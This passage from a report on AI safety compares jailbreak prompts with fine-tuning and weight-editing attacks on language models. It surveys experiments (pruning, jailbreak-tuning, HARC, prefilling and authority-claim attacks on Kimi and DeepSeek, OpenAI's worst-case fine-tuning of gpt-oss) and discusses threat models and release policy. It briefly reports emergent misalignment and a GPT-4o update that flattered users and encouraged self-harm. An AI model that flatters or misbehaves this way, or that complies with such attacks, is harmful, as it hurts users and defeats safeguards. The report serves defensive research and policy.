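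| Attack | What it changes | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | Text | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Searched suffix (GCG) | Text | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with a jailbreak instruction | Text | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Many-shot | Text | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Weights | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

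A single small edit reduced the success of every attack in the table, which supports the view that they all depend on a shared ability to write harmful answers. On the Qwen models, the reduction was smallest for fine-tuning. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the edit cut the score after harmless fine-tuning by about a third, compared with three-quarters or more for the jailbreak prompts. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with a cut of less than half for the many-shot prompt and about seven-eighths for harmless fine-tuning.

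Fine-tuning on harmful examples, by contrast, restored much of the ability that the edit had removed. To measure how complete the recovery was, a separate grader rated the models' answers after fine-tuning and prefilling on a scale from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to an attacker. The unpruned models had a median rating of 9, while the pruned models produced many more answers rated 4 or lower.

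This recovery took only thirty examples, far too few to teach a model about every kind of harm in the test. It separates the two attacks more clearly than any of the activation measurements do, because a prompt can only use the ability the weights still provide, while an attacker who trains the model can rebuild a missing part of it.

The experiment also shows that the ability to write harmful answers is separate from the ability to refuse. The model could still refuse after the researchers pruned the weights behind harmful answers, and it could still write harmful answers if they only disabled refusal. The pruned models refused more than before. Llama declined 70.1% of a set of innocent questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%, so some of the reduction in harm came from extra caution. But pruning also sharply reduced harmful answers when the researchers had disabled refusal, and the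 model often wrote incoherent text instead.

Whether a model can still recognise harmful requests after losing its refusals depends on the edit and on the model. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal by removing weights in two different ways. Qwen2.5 14B correctly labelled 99% of harmful requests before the edits, 63% after one edit and 18% after the other. Some of its explanations also became absurd, such as calling a request harmful because of its spelling. Llama still labelled 99% of harmful requests correctly after either edit, but it began to label many harmless ones as harmful too.

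At least some of the harm fine-tuning can do to a model's safety doesn't depend on the weights that matter for answering harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues reduced this by removing a different small set of weights before the fine-tuning. Removing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally and much less.

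### Where the two attacks meet

Jailbreak-tuning combines a prompt with training by putting jailbreak wording into the harmful training examples. It was among the strongest attacks in *TamperBench*. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' fine-tuning services, and on two open models. Jailbreaks that set a model's helpfulness against its safety training worked best, with harmfulness scores close to the maximum. Using the same jailbreaks after ordinary harmful fine-tuning was less effective, so much of the attack's strength came from training on the jailbreak wording.

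Murphy and colleagues found that prompts that worked better on the original model also tended to work better after jailbreak-tuning, even when they left out prompts that had scored zero before training. They suggest that attackers could use cheap prompt experiments to choose wording for a more expensive fine-tuning attack, and that defenders could use the same experiments to decide what to train against. They caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that were already effective, and that they don't know what causes the link.

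A jailbreak prompt that works better than another before fine-tuning could also work better afterward, even if jailbreaks and fine-tuning share no mechanism. Suppose fine-tuning adds 4 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, log[p / (1 − p)], whatever the prompt. A weak prompt that succeeded 0.1% of the time would then succeed 5% of the time, and a stronger one would go from 10% to 86%. The stronger prompt would still succeed more often, but only because of its initial advantage. A fairer test of a shared mechanism would be whether fine-tuning raises the log-odds more when the prompt contains a jailbreak than when it doesn't.

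Wording with no jailbreaking effect of its own can also strengthen the attack. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a harmfulness score of about 0.35, and adding a harmless instruction about writing style to the examples raised it to 0.7 or more. Meaningless trigger words could have a similar effect, although Murphy and colleagues didn't see it consistently on Llama and Qwen. Perhaps a distinctive cue helps the model learn when to comply without the new behaviour conflicting with its usual refusals. If so, some of jailbreak-tuning's strength comes from the presence of a cue rather than from how jailbreaks work.

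The trend also compares prompts on the same model, so it doesn't show that models that resist jailbreaks also resist fine-tuning attacks. That would have to be true if the two kinds of resistance were the same property.

Changes to the weights can also make jailbreaks fail. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models. They found safety basins like those Chen and colleagues later measured. Each model abruptly lost its refusals once the changes passed a certain size. Harmful fine-tuning removes safety by moving the weights out of the basin.

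Peng and colleagues turned this into a score for each model, which is the average of the following quantity over many random changes:

100 − (attack success rate in percent)

A model scores well if it is safe and stays safe when its weights shift. The four models complied with between 0.19% and 2.5% of plain harmful requests, so an ordinary test barely distinguished them. Their basins differed much more, and models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning. Llama 2's original system prompt made all the models safer, even when their weights were slightly altered.

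Peng and colleagues then took jailbreak prompts that existing attacks had produced for Llama 2 and Vicuna and tried them on slightly altered copies of those models. The prompts succeeded much less often, even though the altered models were still inside the basin and refused plain requests as before. This seems to be because an automated search fits a prompt closely to one exact set of weights, so a small change to the weights can make the prompt fail. The evidence comes from very few prompts. Peng and colleagues also point out that an attacker could search for a prompt that works on several altered copies at once.

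A random change to the weights would therefore help mainly against prompts that attackers had already found. It gives a model no obvious protection against harmful fine-tuning, which can start just as well from slightly different weights. The experiment shows that weights and prompts interact closely, but it also provides a way to make known jailbreaks fail without fixing the weakness that fine-tuning exploits.

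### Repairing the refusal step

These attacks all exploit the fact that a model can lose its refusals while keeping its ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate, and tested this comparison by measuring how many layers the gate occupies. They took the weights whose removal disables refusal and removed only those in a run of consecutive layers. Five to seven layers, or 11% to 16% of each model, were enough to reproduce the full effect.

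The same search found no such narrow region for harmful answers. In Llama, reproducing the full effect took 16 consecutive layers out of 32, and in the two Qwen models, even the best run covering half the layers failed to reproduce it. A model's refusals seem to depend on a small part of it, while its ability to give harmful answers seems to be spread widely. That helps explain why so many attacks get past refusal, but it doesn't mean they all do so in the same way.

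If they did, strengthening the refusal step should protect against both jailbreaks and fine-tuning. HARC, the defence by Chua and colleagues, is a good test because it targets the gap that their activation measurements revealed. It trains a model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together. For a harmful request, the loss is:

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refuse)

Here p_harm and p_refuse are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_refuse is 0.1, the loss is 0.4, and training lowers it by raising p_refuse. HARC applies a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm is detectable only then. Other loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its behaviour on harmless ones close to the original.

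The average harmfulness score across four kinds of jailbreak, rescaled to a 0–1 range, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 on Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary refusal training accounted for some of this drop. In a separate comparison on three of the jailbreaks, training without the two coupling losses reduced the Llama average from 0.49 to 0.23, and training with them reduced it to 0.12. CodeAttack was the hardest to stop, and its score on Llama fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. Chua and colleagues attribute this to its prompts, which produce little of either signal for the training to strengthen.

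They then fine-tuned the protected Llama model on harmful examples. It lost its protection after about 160 examples, roughly as quickly as a model with ordinary refusal training. A model with circuit breaking kept its protection for about 400, although it had done slightly worse than HARC against the jailbreaks, with an average score of 0.12. A model trained with a third method, RepBend, stayed protected throughout the attack, but it had refused 88% of a set of harmless requests even before the attack.

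HARC changes very little of the model, so ordinary users keep a capable model that rarely refuses harmless requests. Chua and colleagues suggest that this also makes HARC easy to undo, because an attacker has only a small change to reverse. A defence can therefore close the gap that several jailbreaks use and still leave the model almost as easy to attack by fine-tuning as before.

HARC strengthens the refusal step, while the edit by Orgad and colleagues damages the model's ability to produce harmful content. Both methods protected models against most of the prompts in these tests, but a modest amount of harmful fine-tuning undid much of that protection because the harmful knowledge was still in the weights. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, which lacked that knowledge, resisted harmful fine-tuning for thousands of steps.

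## What the difference means for threat models and safety testing

A safety test should include the attacks that people can carry out. Someone with only a chat window can't retrain the model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain it, edit it and give it any prompt. Because a model can resist one kind of attack and fail against the other, a developer needs a threat model (an account of who might attack and what they have access to) before deciding which test results are relevant.

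### Four kinds of access

| Access | Attacks available | Safeguards that still operate | Who can repair a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat model | Prompts, plus prefilling if the company allows it | Refusals, filters, account checks and bans | The company, for all users at once |
| Hosted model with a fine-tuning service | Prompts, and training on examples the customer submits | Filters, account checks, screening of training data, and whatever refusals survive the training | The company, which can also delete the customer's model |
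| Published weights | Every attack on text, activations or weights | Only what is built into the weights | Nobody, for copies that people already hold |
| Stolen weights | The same as for published weights | Only what is built into the weights | Nobody, for the stolen copy, though the company can still repair its own service |

Against users of a hosted chat model, only jailbreak resistance matters, and this means the resistance of the whole service, including its filters. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, for less than an estimated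 $14,000. A company that hosts its model can also undo its mistakes. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

A company that offers fine-tuning exposes its model to weight-space attacks even if the weights never leave the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, with safety mitigations. Earlier that year, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) had called the guardrails of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro "illusory". Because the company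 controls the training, it can reject suspicious examples or, as Qi, Panda and colleagues did, protect the opening tokens of answers. But Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, one person can attack the model and share the result, so the least skilled users don't have to do it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, treats the abliteration of open-weight models as a problem in its own right. The developer can slow the spread by no longer offering the download, or it can publish a safer replacement. But it can't change or delete existing copies, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million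 downloads a month.

Stolen weights allow the same attacks, but the attacker is probably better funded. A group able to break into a leading AI company can presumably pay for thousands of training steps, so a defence that only makes fine-tuning more expensive may achieve little, and the main safeguard is to prevent the theft. Stolen weights also give the thief the gradients that suffix searches such as GCG need, so the thief can use the copy to search for jailbreak prompts that work on the hosted model.

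### Where open and closed models overlap

Open models have to resist more than fine-tuning, so the threats can't be split neatly into jailbreaks for closed models and fine-tuning for open ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an example. Moonshot prepared for the release by cutting material about hacking from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

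In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) then tested the model for FAR.AI. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they began each answer with the same short text, it complied with up to 99.4%. An attacker who has these weights therefore has little reason to train them, and a defence that only obstructs training would have made no difference. However, the compliance rate doesn't show how much the missing hacking material weakened the answers.

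DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has public weights, but Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked it entirely through DeepSeek's own programming interface. The model refused every direct request. Three attacks then succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area of harm tested:

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to write | Attacker's time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
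| Jailbreak already public | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User's message and system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak was written for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked without changes. DeepSeek could block it on its own service, but people who have downloaded the weights will always be able to use it, so whether the flaw can be fixed depends on how people access the model. The table also shows that "hosted" covers several levels of access, since a developer using the API may control text that a person in a chat window can't change.

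Private models can inherit weaknesses from public ones. Many companies fine-tune a released chat model for their own product and keep the result private. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *One Leak Away* by fine-tuning eight released chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each on five ordinary datasets, including maths and programming problems. Their simulated attacker had the released model's weights but couldn't query the private model while preparing the attack.

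Prompts from an ordinary GCG search on the released model succeeded on its private fine-tuned versions 9.4% to 39.6% of the time, depending on the model. Tan and colleagues designed a search that favours prompts likely to keep working after fine-tuning, and those prompts succeeded 62.6% to 89.0% of the time. For all eight models, this was higher than the rate for GCG with full access to the private version. A well-known persona jailbreak that uses no knowledge of the released model succeeded at most 9.0% of the time.

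Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker could look for prompts that work on several altered copies of a model. The new search does roughly this, using other fine-tuned versions of the released model. The private models in the experiment were the researchers' own and had no filters, so a commercial service would probably be harder to attack. Still, a company that builds on public weights should test its product with prompts optimised on those weights. If its own weights are stolen, lightly retraining the hosted model may not stop the prompts a thief finds with them.

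Some proposed forms of release would fall between the classes in the first table. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model so that some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the company's server. The company could then watch for misuse and withdraw its part. But attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this gets as the company hides more.

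### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran its own attacks on the model's weights to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone else modified it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the usual release test, which counts refusals of unsafe prompts, covers only the version that the developer publishes.

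They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it for dangerous skills in biology and cybersecurity. It learned to answer specialist biology questions with the help of a web browser, and practised cybersecurity on 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

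Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, to see whether the attacked model came near the "High" capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had rated o3 below it. The researchers also compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to see whether publishing the attacked model would give attackers anything new.

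The attack worked much better in biology than in cybersecurity. On one set of questions about biological threats, the unmodified model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked version did better than human experts. The attacked version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

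In cybersecurity, the extra training produced little improvement. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals couldn't reveal any ability that refusals had hidden. In biology, by contrast, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

Fine-tuning removed gpt-oss's refusals with only mild adjustment of the training settings. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because the fine-tuned version was still less capable than o3 overall and added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI's study measured what the model could do once its safeguards were gone, rather than how much fine-tuning those safeguards could withstand.

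Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what those could already do for an attacker, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Other limits of the study make it look less dangerous. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to teach the model the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The filtering had roughly halved several biology datasets, with no clear effect on the model's biology skills. OpenAI also ran the main tests and made the release decision itself.

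The result also depended on which models were available in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each improving only slightly on the last, could reach dangerous levels of capability without any single release standing out.

### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a model without filters gives harmful answers to 2% of requests under the testers' best jailbreak, and to 85% of plain requests after fine-tuning. Whether the developer should release the model depends on the form of release and the knowledge it contains.

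If the company offers only a chat service, no user can carry out the attack that produced the 85%. The 2% still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A filter that blocks nine harmful answers in ten lowers the chance per try to 0.2%. If the company also bans the account after ten tries, the overall chance is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%. Real tries are less independent, so the 87% is too high, but much of the protection clearly comes from the service. With the filter and the bans, the company could reasonably offer the model even if the model had some dangerous knowledge.

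The 85% is relevant when a company offers fine-tuning. If screening rejects 80% of malicious training jobs and the output filter again blocks 90% of harmful answers, the success rate is 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.1, or 1.7%, assuming the two safeguards fail independently. But an attacker who can disguise the training examples may also be able to teach the model to disguise its answers. If the filter then catches nothing, the success rate is 17%. A cautious company would offer fine-tuning only for a weaker model.

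If the company publishes the weights, the filter and the bans no longer apply, and the 85% stands. The decision now depends on what a successful attacker gains. With a dangerous-skills test scored from 0 to 100, a crude measure is:

added help = success rate × (score of the attacked model − score of the best open model already available)

Suppose fine-tuning succeeds 85% of the time and the attacked model scores 60. If the best existing open model scores 58, the added help is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, and publishing the weights changes little. If the best one scores 20, the added help is 0.85 × 40 = 34, and the developer should keep the weights private. Halving the success rate of fine-tuning would still leave 17, ten times the added help in the first case. What the model knows can therefore matter more than a large improvement in its resistance. Comparing each release only with existing open models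 can miss a large total increase, because 20 releases that each added two points would take open models from 20 to 60 while each looked harmless.

Now suppose the developer had kept the dangerous material out of the training data, and the attacked model scores only 22 when the best existing model scores 20. It still agrees to 85% of harmful requests, but the added help is again 1.7. Before publishing, testers should repeat the skills test after training the model on the missing material, and again with that material also in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models fail when an attacker combines the two.

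If someone stole the private model with an added help of 34, the developer would face the case it decided to avoid. The 85% is therefore useful even if the developer never plans to publish the model, because it helps show how much damage a theft could do and how well the developer should guard the weights.

### Tampering tests for models that stay private

It is less clear whether a fine-tuning result should also count as evidence about jailbreaks of a hosted model. Che and colleagues argue that it should, because it can give early warning of jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Critics can reply that such a test warns of attacks that users of a hosted model cannot carry out.

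In the data from Che and colleagues, the best tampering attack restored most of the lost biology knowledge for four of the eight unlearning methods, while the best prompt restored almost none. These may be four false alarms about jailbreaks, or a better prompt attack may exist, since the researchers tried only five kinds in that comparison. When tampering works and prompting doesn't, the result stays ambiguous until someone finds a prompt that works or many capable people have looked for one and failed.

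The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. If it had to cancel the release, it could offer almost no hosted models, because at least one attack in *TamperBench* succeeded against each of the 21 models. If it instead searches harder for jailbreaks and watches accounts more closely, a false alarm does little harm. Mild tampering, such as pruning or harmless fine-tuning, is a more suitable warning test than harmful fine-tuning because it predicted jailbreaks better.

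Tampering had another use in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. For the biology comparison, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most that an attacker could get from the closed model, either by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The estimate shows what a jailbreak would give the attacker, and so how much the company is relying on its filters, though it doesn't predict whether a jailbreak exists. For a model that stays private, making this estimate seems a better reason to tamper with the model than setting a minimum standard for fine-tuning resistance.

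### What official guidance and developers' frameworks ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one optional way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules applied to new models from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission would begin enforcing them a year later, with recalls as a possible measure. The Commission says that the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

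That chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life and says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. Now that OpenAI has published a malicious fine-tuning test, another company would struggle to argue that refusal counts alone meet that standard for open weights. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, lists refusal training among the code's examples of safety measures, along with phased access that starts with registered API users. Phased access looks more useful for a model whose weights will become public, because the company can still fix problems it finds before releasing them, whereas refusal training rarely survives fine-tuning.

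The code deals with stolen weights separately. Its sixth commitment, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires adequate cybersecurity against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It exempts any model less capable than at least one model that the public can download. The reasoning resembles the formula above, because a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one. As open models improve, this rule exempts a growing number of closed models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are only 6 to 12 months behind, so the requirement may not last long for any given model.

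The British guidance covers tampering in more detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" before an open-weight release. The institute's researchers consider it especially important to curate the training data to reduce the risk and to give auditors full access to the model to measure the risk. The institute also suggests releasing a model in stages and keeping high-risk models closed. These recommendations are the researchers' best judgements and have no legal force.

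Casper and colleagues want tests to cover more than fine-tuning. An attacker can also prune a model, merge it with another or compress it by storing its weights less precisely, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant defences against these changes. Casper and colleagues also doubt, as O'Brien and colleagues do, that needing thousands of training steps would deter many attackers.

Few developers report following this advice. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, although some developers may have done such work without reporting it. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tampering tests, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI released it without tamper-resistant safeguards.
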